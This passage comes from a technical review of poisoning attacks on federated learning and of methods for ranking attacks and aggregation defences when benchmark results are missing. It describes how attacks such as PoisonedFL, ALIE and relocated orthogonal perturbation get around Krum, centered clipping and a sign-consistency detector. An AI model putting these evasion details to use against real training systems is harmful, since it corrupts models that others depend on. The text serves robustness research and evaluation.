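Krum's losses are small partly because its accuracy is low even without an attack, at 73.5% compared with 81.6% for EnCAgg. When 12 of the 20 clients were malicious, EnCAgg reached at least 80% accuracy under both attacks, while every other rule fell to about 20% or less.

ALIE did surprisingly well with only two malicious clients. The published formula would give a z of 0 or 0.13 here, depending on the version, and a z that small should do little damage. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe ALIE as moving updates against the honest mean, so they may have run a different attack under the same name.

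The results also don't show how much the pauses mattered, because the malicious clients followed the changing strategy in all of these tests. The stated malicious share is only an upper limit on the share of crafted updates. If each of the 12 malicious clients attacked half the time, crafted updates would average 30% of all updates and make up a majority in only 0.3% of rounds. A paper that uses such a strategy should report how often the clients attack and include a run in which they never pause.

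#### Taking turns against Krum

How much pausing weakens an attack depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious and take turns, so that five attack in each round while the other five send honest updates. Under the mean, this halves the damage per round.

Krum selects only one update, so five attackers per round may be enough, and ten attackers could take turns. In the simplified case from the section on malicious shares, ten attackers can place a crafted update 1.27r from the honest mean and still have Krum select it. With five attackers, and a server that still allows for ten, the distance is 1.11r. Taking turns shortens the distance by only about an eighth, and each client behaves honestly half the time. If all ten attacked together every second round, they would average only 0.64r per round.

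Taking turns could therefore move attacks on Krum up a ranking relative to attacks on the mean. It might also help against defences that keep records on individual clients, though FLDetector could flag an attacker who switches between honest and crafted updates as inconsistent.

### Coordination across rounds

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that limiting the attackers' influence in each round is not enough. Attackers can coordinate across rounds so that small errors add up until training diverges, even when all clients have IID data. The paper's proposed defense combines centered clipping with client momentum.

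Momentum helps because a running average of gradients smooths out chance variation between batches. If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9, the standard deviation of this variation eventually falls to 23% of its original value. In the notation of the last section, if chance variation E is 3 and clients have the same data, the spread of honest updates falls from 3 to 0.7, which leaves much less room for ALIE or Min-Max. But if differences between clients' data add a lasting spread B of 4, the total falls only from 5 to 4.1. Momentum should therefore weaken these attacks more on IID data than on non-IID data.

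*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes ALIE and inner product manipulation as attacks that are coupled across rounds, and reports that centered clipping with momentum does well against both. It then introduces an attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, that gets around this defence by using the momentum that the server sends to clients. The server also uses this momentum as the reference for clipping, so an attacker who knows it can keep an update within the clipping radius τ and avoid being clipped.

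#### How PoisonedFL keeps its direction

PoisonedFL, from Xie and colleagues, makes coordination across rounds the main part of the attack. At the start, the attacker draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every parameter. These signs form a list s that stays the same throughout training. In each round, all malicious clients send

u* = λ · (v ⊙ s)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists parameter by parameter, v sets the relative size of the change to each parameter, and λ sets the overall size. The attacker estimates v from the last change in the global model, after subtracting an estimate of the attack's own contribution. This makes the sizes resemble those in honest updates without requiring access to any.

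The attacker sets λ to c times the length of the last change in the global model, with c starting at 8. The attacker then checks whether the model's changes over the past 50 rounds match the signs in s more often than chance would explain. If they don't, the server has probably filtered out the crafted updates, so the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of about 0.5. In a 50-round training run like the FedAvg example above, this adjustment would have almost no time to work.

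A simple calculation shows why keeping the direction matters. Suppose an attack moves each parameter by one step per round, and a certain share of the signs flips at random between rounds. The typical distance moved is:

| Signs that flip each round | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 95 |
| 40% | 3.8 | 39 |

Coordination makes a modest difference over 10 rounds but a very large one over 1,000. Xie and colleagues measured a flipping rate above 35% throughout training for MPAF, even though MPAF pulls towards the same random model in every round. This is probably because once a parameter overshoots its target, the next update pushes it back.

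#### The test and its results

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets, training for 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They gave five of the seven competing attacks access to all honest updates, while PoisonedFL had none. These are the attack impacts on MNIST for the rules defined earlier:

| Rule | Strongest other attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 4.7 (tailored) | 73.2 |
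| Median | 4.0 (MPAF) | 81.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1 (MPAF) | 86.6 |
| Norm clipping | 28.7 (MPAF) | 87.9 |
| FLTrust | 9.1 (Min-Max) | 85.2 |

Across all datasets and defences, PoisonedFL did clearly more damage than every other attack in 32 of 40 cases. Six of the other eight were effectively ties, with the model doing no better than guessing.

One of PoisonedFL's two losses was to the Fang attack on the Purchase dataset with trimmed mean. Fang raised the error rate to 70.0% and PoisonedFL to 53.9%, although PoisonedFL moved the model about 11 times as far from its starting point as Fang did. The distance an attack moves the model is a poor measure of the damage, because a shorter move against the direction of training can do more harm than a long one in a random direction.

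PoisonedFL also adjusts the size of its updates, so coordination alone may not explain its lead. When Xie and colleagues replaced this adjustment with one very large fixed scale, the attack worked about as well against the median, trimmed mean and norm clipping, but much less well against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates or clients. Running PoisonedFL with new random signs in every round would show more directly how much the fixed direction contributes.

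Coordination also leaves a pattern that a server can look for. Xie and colleagues tried a defence that flags clients whose signs rarely change. It caught the original attack, but failed once each malicious client flipped about 8% of its signs at random in each round and made those changes tiny. The other 92% of the push still went in the fixed direction, so an attack with these flips would cover about 920 steps in 1,000 rounds in the simple calculation above. Random flips therefore reduce the distance covered far less than a drifting direction does.

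### Best-round, final-round and average accuracy

The effect of timing on a ranking also depends on which accuracy the experimenter reports. Here is an invented example with 100 rounds of training. A steady attack runs in every round, an early attack stops after round 40, and a late attack starts after round 80. The table shows accuracy at five points:

| Attack | Round 20 | Round 40 | Round 60 | Round 80 | Round 100 |
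|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 65 | 73 | 78 | 80 |
| Steady | 35 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 60 |
| Early | 10 | 10 | 55 | 72 | 79 |
| Late | 50 | 65 | 73 | 78 | 10 |

The attack impacts calculated from these five points are:

| Attack | Best round | Final round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Early | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Late | 2 | 70 | 14 |

Each attack ranks first on one of the three measures. The late attack reduces the final model's accuracy to chance but has almost no effect on accuracy in the best round.

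Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define the output of training as the model with the highest validation accuracy over all rounds. They state that their accuracy without an attack comes from the best round, and their definition implies the same for runs under attack. This definition works for attacks that run from the start, but a late attack could score close to zero even if it ruined the final model.

If the server deploys the last model, final-round accuracy is the relevant measure. Average accuracy over the last few rounds is less sensitive to chance, as long as the attack started well before them. Average accuracy over all rounds makes sense when people use the model during training, but an attack that only slows learning can then rank high.

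### A small set of schedules

A shared grid could run every attack on four schedules:

| Schedule | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|
| Always on | all |
| Early | the first half |
| Late | the second half |
| Intermittent | a random half, the same rounds for every attack |

The last three schedules have the same number of attack rounds, so differences between them come from the attack's timing rather than its length. In the intermittent schedule, all malicious clients should attack together, which keeps the malicious share the same in every attacked round. The experimenter should either keep the learning rate constant or report how much of the total step size falls in the attacked rounds.

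The early schedule can also show whether training has a critical learning period, an early phase in which damage has lasting effects. After an early attack, the model has half the rounds left to recover. If it ends with lower accuracy than an unattacked model reaches in half the rounds, the attack did more harm than losing the first half of training would. The unattacked runs already include this halfway accuracy.

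In the small grid from earlier, each additional schedule requires 145 runs if the experimenter reuses the tuned settings. Saved models reduce the computing time, because the late schedule can continue from the middle of a run without an attack, and the early schedule from the middle of an always-on run, as long as the experimenter also saves the state of the rule and the attack. The three extra schedules then take the equivalent of 290 full runs, or about three days on eight GPUs at two hours per run.

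## How to rank attacks and rules when cells are empty

Even a carefully run grid will have empty cells. How much they matter depends on whether the goal is to rank attacks or rules.

### Ranking attacks and ranking rules

Let I(a, r) be the impact of attack a on rule r. The usual score for an attack is its average over the R rules in the table:

score(a) = (1/R) · Σ I(a, r), summed over all rules r

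An attack's average damage across the rules in the table is its expected damage when the attacker must choose without knowing the rule and every rule is equally likely. An attacker who knows the rule can ignore the average and pick the attack that works best against it.

Choosing a rule is a different problem. The server settles on a rule before training, and the attacker picks an attack afterwards. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible will pick the most damaging attack available. If A(r) is the accuracy without an attack, the server can therefore count only on

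worst-case accuracy(r) = A(r) − max I(a, r), with the maximum over all attacks a

A table covers only some of the attacks that exist or that someone could design. Apart from random variation, adding an attack can lower a rule's worst-case accuracy but never raise it. The measured worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and the gap is probably largest for rules tested only against weak attacks. A tailored attack is often the strongest one against its rule, so leaving it out makes the rule look safer than it is.

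Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results for CIFAR-10 with AlexNet show how large this effect can be. The table gives worst-case accuracy for three sets of attacks, when the attacker sees the honest updates:

| Rule | Fang and ALIE only | Plus Min-Max and Min-Sum | Plus the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.1 | 36.8 | 30.8 |
| Median | 44.8 | 25.9 | 24.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.9 | 26.1 | 21.9 |
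| Bulyan | 33.1 | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 59.8 | 35.3 | 19.8 |
| Validation defence with trimmed mean | 57.9 | 23.9 | 10.5 |
| Krum | 31.7 | 23.4 | 9.9 |

Adaptive federated averaging and the validation defence look far better than the other rules when only the Fang attack and ALIE are included, but they rank fifth and sixth when all five attacks are. If the only empty cell were the tailored attack on adaptive federated averaging, that rule would have a worst-case accuracy of 35.3% and rank first, ahead of Multi-Krum at 30.8%.

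One objection is that real attackers may not know the rule. In that case the second column is closer to what matters, though it still includes the Fang attack, which uses the rule. Another objection is that an empty cell could be a sign that the rule is strong, if people tried to design an attack and failed. But the cell may also be empty because the rule is new or nobody has tried.

### Average and worst case in a study of hybrid defences

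Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, looked for a rule that does well on average and also avoids severe failures. They proposed two defences that combine existing ones. In each round, Hybrid-R tries every rule in its set and keeps the result with the lowest loss on 100 held-out examples. Hybrid-NR runs the rules without held-out data and applies another defence, FreqFed, to their results. FreqFed keeps the largest cluster of updates with similar low-frequency components.

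Yue and colleagues tested the defences with 30 clients on three tasks, using four untargeted attacks and two backdoor attacks. No defence was best everywhere. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the average impact on both hybrids stayed well below 10 points even when 30–50% of clients were malicious. They justify averaging with the example of a company that trains separate models in different regions, each with its own attackers. Averaging makes sense if the six attacks are about equally common, but not if attackers everywhere switch to whichever works best.

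They judge the worst case from separate graphs for each attack and don't give a worst-case score. The graphs matter because the average can hide a failure. FreqFed had a low average impact when 20–50% of clients were malicious but was vulnerable to sign flipping. Centered clipping failed completely on all three tasks under relocated orthogonal perturbation, the attack designed to get around it.

Yue and colleagues' measure of impact is also flawed because it takes the absolute difference between accuracy with and without the attack, so an attack that raises accuracy counts as damage. By this measure, ALIE would count as a successful attack on Krum on the shopping records, where it raised accuracy by 15.8 points.

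Looking for the worst single attack can miss combinations of attacks. FreqFed withstood inner product manipulation and a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin when each ran alone, but its clustering failed when half the malicious clients used one attack and half used the other. But combining attacks doesn't always help the attacker. Balance, a defence that compares updates with one computed from the server's own data, lost more than 40 points to Neurotoxin alone and less than 40 to either reported combination.

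The hybrids had an advantage in these comparisons because none of the six attacks was designed to target them. Yue and colleagues then designed one that was, called TrapSetter. The attacker estimates the next global model, searches nearby for a model with very low accuracy, and sends updates that would move a plain average toward that model. When 30–50% of clients were malicious, TrapSetter did 5 to 15 points more damage to Hybrid-R than the other attacks, so omitting it would have made Hybrid-R's worst case look better by that amount.

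### One empty cell and three different answers

Here is an invented table of attack impacts. Attack A has no version for the median:

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 10 | – |
| B | 33 | 13 | 5 |

If we average whatever cells each attack has, A leads by 22 points to 17. On the two rules they share, B leads by 23 to 22. Over all three rules, with x as A's missing value, A leads only if

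(34 + 10 + x)/3 > (33 + 13 + 5)/3, or x > 7

Averaging the available cells is the least defensible of these. It amounts to filling A's empty cell for the median with A's own average of 22, although B reached only 5 against that rule. A therefore benefits from having no figure for a rule that is hard to attack.

#### Using only shared cells

Comparing attacks only on the rules they share removes this advantage, but it also discards B's result for the median. The ranking can then depend on which other attacks are in the table. If we add a third attack that has a version only for Krum, Krum becomes the only rule all three share, and A now leads B by 34 to 33 even though their results haven't changed.

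Comparing two attacks at a time avoids that problem but can produce a cycle:

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 30 | – |
| D | – | 20 | 30 |
| E | 20 | – | 20 |

C beats D on trimmed mean, D beats E on the median, and E beats C on Krum. No ranking agrees with all three comparisons.

#### Bounds on the missing value

We can also check the ranking for every possible value of x. An attacker can always send honest updates, so 0 is a reasonable lower bound. The upper bound is the damage that reduces the model to guessing. On a ten-class task where the median has 65.5% accuracy without an attack, that is about 55.5 points. A's average then lies between 14.7 and 33.2. B's average of 17 is inside that range, so we can't tell from the table which attack is stronger.

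Running a transferred version of attack A against the median could narrow the range. Anyone who re-derives A for the median can keep the transferred version if it works better, so A's best version does at least as much damage as the transferred one. A therefore leads if the transferred version lowers accuracy by 8 points, but the comparison is still open if it lowers accuracy by only 3.

Bounds work poorly when many cells are empty. With k of K cells filled and missing values between L and U, the range for the average has a width of

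(K − k)(U − L)/K

The XFED paper reports no figures for the Fang attack under six of its ten rules. If each missing value could be anywhere from 0 to 60 points, the attack's average across the ten rules could vary by 36 points.

The same method works for rules. The worst known impacts in the invented table are 34 for Krum, 13 for trimmed mean and 5 for the median. The median therefore remains the least damaged rule unless A's impact on it exceeds 13 points.

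#### Predicting the missing value

A simple model adds a strength for each attack to a weakness for each rule:

I(a, r) ≈ strength(a) + weakness(r)

On the shared rules, A does 1 point less damage than B on average, so the model predicts 5 − 1 = 4 points for A on the median. B then leads 17 to 16. With a single empty cell, filling it this way gives the same winner as using only shared cells.

The model assumes that an attack's advantage is the same on every rule, which is exactly what tailoring changes. We can test it on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 results by hiding one tailored result at a time and predicting it from the remaining 34 cells:

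| Hidden cell | Predicted impact | Actual impact |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive federated averaging | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| Validation defence with trimmed mean | 39.1 | 56.3 |

The other four attacks averaged only about 15 and 20 points of damage on these two rules, less than on most of the others, so the model underestimated the damage from a tailored attack. With the predicted value, adaptive federated averaging would still rank first, with a worst-case accuracy of 31.6%, so a prediction can't replace running the attack.

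#### The gap to the best attack

Another score compares each attack with the best one on the same rule:

gap(a, r) = max I(b, r) − I(a, r), with the maximum over all attacks b

A smaller average gap means a stronger attack. Attack A's gaps are 0 on Krum and 3 on trimmed mean, which average 1.5. Attack B's are 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33, so B leads. With this score, an attack gains no advantage from being tested only on weak rules. In a complete table, the score ranks attacks the same way average impact does, so it is useful only when cells are empty.

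But B's gap on the median is 0 only because no other attack has a figure there. If A could take 20 points from the median, B's gap would be 15. The more empty cells there are, the easier it is for an attack to rank as the best on a rule. A cautious version would count a rule only if several attacks have figures for it.

Dividing by the best attack's impact instead of subtracting from it can also make a small difference look large. On the shopping records, the impact on adaptive federated averaging was 3.4 points for the tailored attack and 1.5 for the Fang attack. The Fang attack therefore achieved only 44% of the best attack's impact, but the gap is less than 2 points and each figure comes from three runs.

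### Pairwise comparison models

Chess ratings deal with missing results easily, because two players can have ratings without ever having played each other. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examine whether such ratings suit machine learning. In the Elo system, the predicted chance that player i beats player j depends on the difference between their ratings:

p(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

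To rate attacks this way, we can treat each rule as a match between every two attacks that have figures for it. An attack with an empty cell plays no matches on that rule. In the invented table, A wins on Krum and B wins on trimmed mean, so they get equal ratings. The ratings ignore the size of each win, and they ignore B's result on the median because A has no figure there. A model that uses the margins instead of the wins is essentially the additive model above and has the same weakness.

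Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. Balduzzi and colleagues give a counterexample from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. A version of Elo that gives each player extra parameters to describe such cycles picked all three correctly, but a table with a dozen rules contains little data for estimating those parameters for each attack.

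Near-identical attacks can also distort the ratings. Suppose A beats B on two-thirds of the rules, B beats C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. All three get the same Elo rating. Adding an exact copy of B puts A 29 points above B and C 29 points below B, because the attack that A tends to beat and C tends to lose to now counts twice.

### Nash averaging

Plain averages have the same problem with similar rules. In this invented example, two attacks are equally strong on average:

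| Attack | Krum | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| G | 15 | 25 | 20 |

Now suppose the experimenter adds Multi-Krum and Bulyan, and both give the same results as Krum. F's average rises to 25 and G's falls to 17.5. The added results show only that F works against rules that resemble Krum, yet they make F look much stronger. This could happen in FLPoison, where four of the 17 defences use Krum's scores.

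Balduzzi and colleagues want an evaluation method whose results don't change when someone adds a redundant copy of an agent or a task. Here the attacks are the agents and the rules are the tasks. Their method, Nash averaging, treats the table as a game in which one player picks an attack to maximize impact and the other picks a rule to minimize it. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly (the maximum-entropy equilibrium). Each attack's score is its expected impact against the equilibrium mix of rules.

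In the example with two rules, the server picks Krum with probability q. F's expected impact is then 30q + 10(1 − q) and G's is 15q + 25(1 − q). They are equal at q = 1/2, where both attacks score 20. With the two copies of Krum in the table, the server splits the same probability of 1/2 among the three Krum entries, and both attacks still score 20.

Real rules are rarely exact copies. If F took only 29 points from one of the three rules, the server would move all the probability it gives the Krum family to that rule, but both attacks' scores would change only to 19.8. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that this resistance to copies lets evaluators include all available data without first removing duplicates, and it traces the method to maximal lotteries, an older idea from voting theory.

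#### Where Nash averaging goes wrong

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that the method may score agents on only a few tasks even when many results are available. This happens with Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 results. The tailored attack does the most damage to each of the seven rules, so the attacker always picks it. The server always responds with Multi-Krum, which loses the least to that attack. The method then scores every attack on Multi-Krum alone. Min-Sum scores 30.8 points to Min-Max's 27.8, although Min-Max has the higher average over all seven rules.

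Ignoring copies also prevents anyone from giving a rule more weight by entering it several times. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* counts the lack of a way to weight tasks as a disadvantage. If most real servers use the plain mean, an attacker who doesn't know which rule a server uses should give the mean more weight, even if it looks redundant in the table.

Ties are common too, because every attack that the attacker uses in equilibrium gets the same score. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari games, human players tied with the best programs.

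Nash averaging also needs a complete table. In the invented example with A and B, the server would always pick the median as long as x is below 10. The ranking would then depend entirely on the empty cell, with A ahead if x is greater than 5 and B ahead if x is less than 5. Nash averaging solves the problem of redundant rules but can make missing results a bigger problem.

### Missing results in FLPoison

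In FLPoison's defence results, Zhang and colleagues use a dash for runs that failed because a defence's settings didn't suit the task. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, averaged 70.3% on MNIST but has no CIFAR-10 results and doesn't appear in the CIFAR-10 ranking.

Whether to count such a failure against the defence depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to use FoolsGold with its published settings needs to know that it may not run, while someone comparing the ideas behind defences should adjust the settings and try again, so leaving the defence out of the average doesn't help either of them.

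DeepSight, a backdoor defence that groups similar updates, seems to lack one CIFAR-10 result. The other defences with CIFAR-10 results have four each, one per training setting. DeepSight's average of 52.9% matches the average of three values (64.0, 23.6 and 71.2), though a fourth value of about 52.8 would give the same average.

If only one result is missing, bounds work well. DeepSight, for example, lacks a result for one of four settings. Its accuracy there probably lies between 10% (random guessing) and about 75% (the highest average without an attack), which would put its average over the four settings between 42.2% and 58.5%. DeepSight ranks 15th among the 17 rules with results (including the plain mean), and any average in this range would keep it between 13th and 16th.

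Comparing DeepSight with a single rival is harder, because the ranking can depend on which result DeepSight is missing. Auror, another defence based on clustering, averages 55.8% over four settings. If DeepSight is missing the non-IID result under FedOpt, Auror leads by 54.0% to 52.9% on the three settings they share. If DeepSight is missing the IID result instead, it leads by 52.9% to 51.9%.

The averages for defences also seem to include runs without an attack. On MNIST with FedSGD and IID data, the figures for the 17 defences and the plain mean average 77.9%. The eight attack averages for the same setting average only 75.5%, but adding the result without an attack as a ninth value raises this to 77.9%. If the defence averages do include these runs, they overstate accuracy under attack by about 2 points in this setting and give a small advantage to defences that are more accurate without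 an attack.

### Random seeds and the choice of rules

A ranking can also change by chance, because random seeds set the starting model and the division of data. On the two shared rules in the invented table, B leads A by 1 point. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and each cell is the average of three independent runs. The difference between the two attacks' averages then has a standard error of 1.2 points. If there was no prior reason to think either attack was stronger, the chance that B is stronger is about 81%. A 1-point lead would need 16 runs per cell to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

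For a larger table, the experimenter can estimate this uncertainty by resampling. For each cell, a program randomly draws as many runs as the cell contains, with replacement. It then recalculates the ranking, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The experimenter can report how often each attack comes first and the range of ranks it usually gets. If attacks share seeds, the program should draw the same seeds for all of them. With only three runs per cell, resampling underestimates the standard error by about 18%, so the real ranges are somewhat wider.

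In worst-case scores, chance makes a rule with more filled cells look slightly worse than an equally robust rule with fewer. If eight attacks do equal damage to a rule and each result has a standard error of 1.2 points, the highest result will overstate the damage by about 1.6 points on average, compared with about 0.7 points for two attacks. As with tuning, the remedy is to measure the most damaging attack again in new runs.

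More runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of rules. Across the seven rules in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 results, Min-Max has an average impact of 33.1 points and Min-Sum 31.0. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a lead of that size over seven rules would be unlikely to come from chance. But the lead depends heavily on the validation defence, where Min-Max has an impact of 42.9 points and Min-Sum 21.5. Min-Sum leads by 32.6 to 31.4 if that defence is left out, and the two attacks tie at 33.3 if adaptive federated averaging is left out instead.

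Recomputing the ranking with one rule removed at a time requires no new training, so every paper that ranks attacks can include this check. If the order changes, the paper should name the rule responsible. For Min-Max and Min-Sum, the ranking depends on whether a server might use that validation defence.
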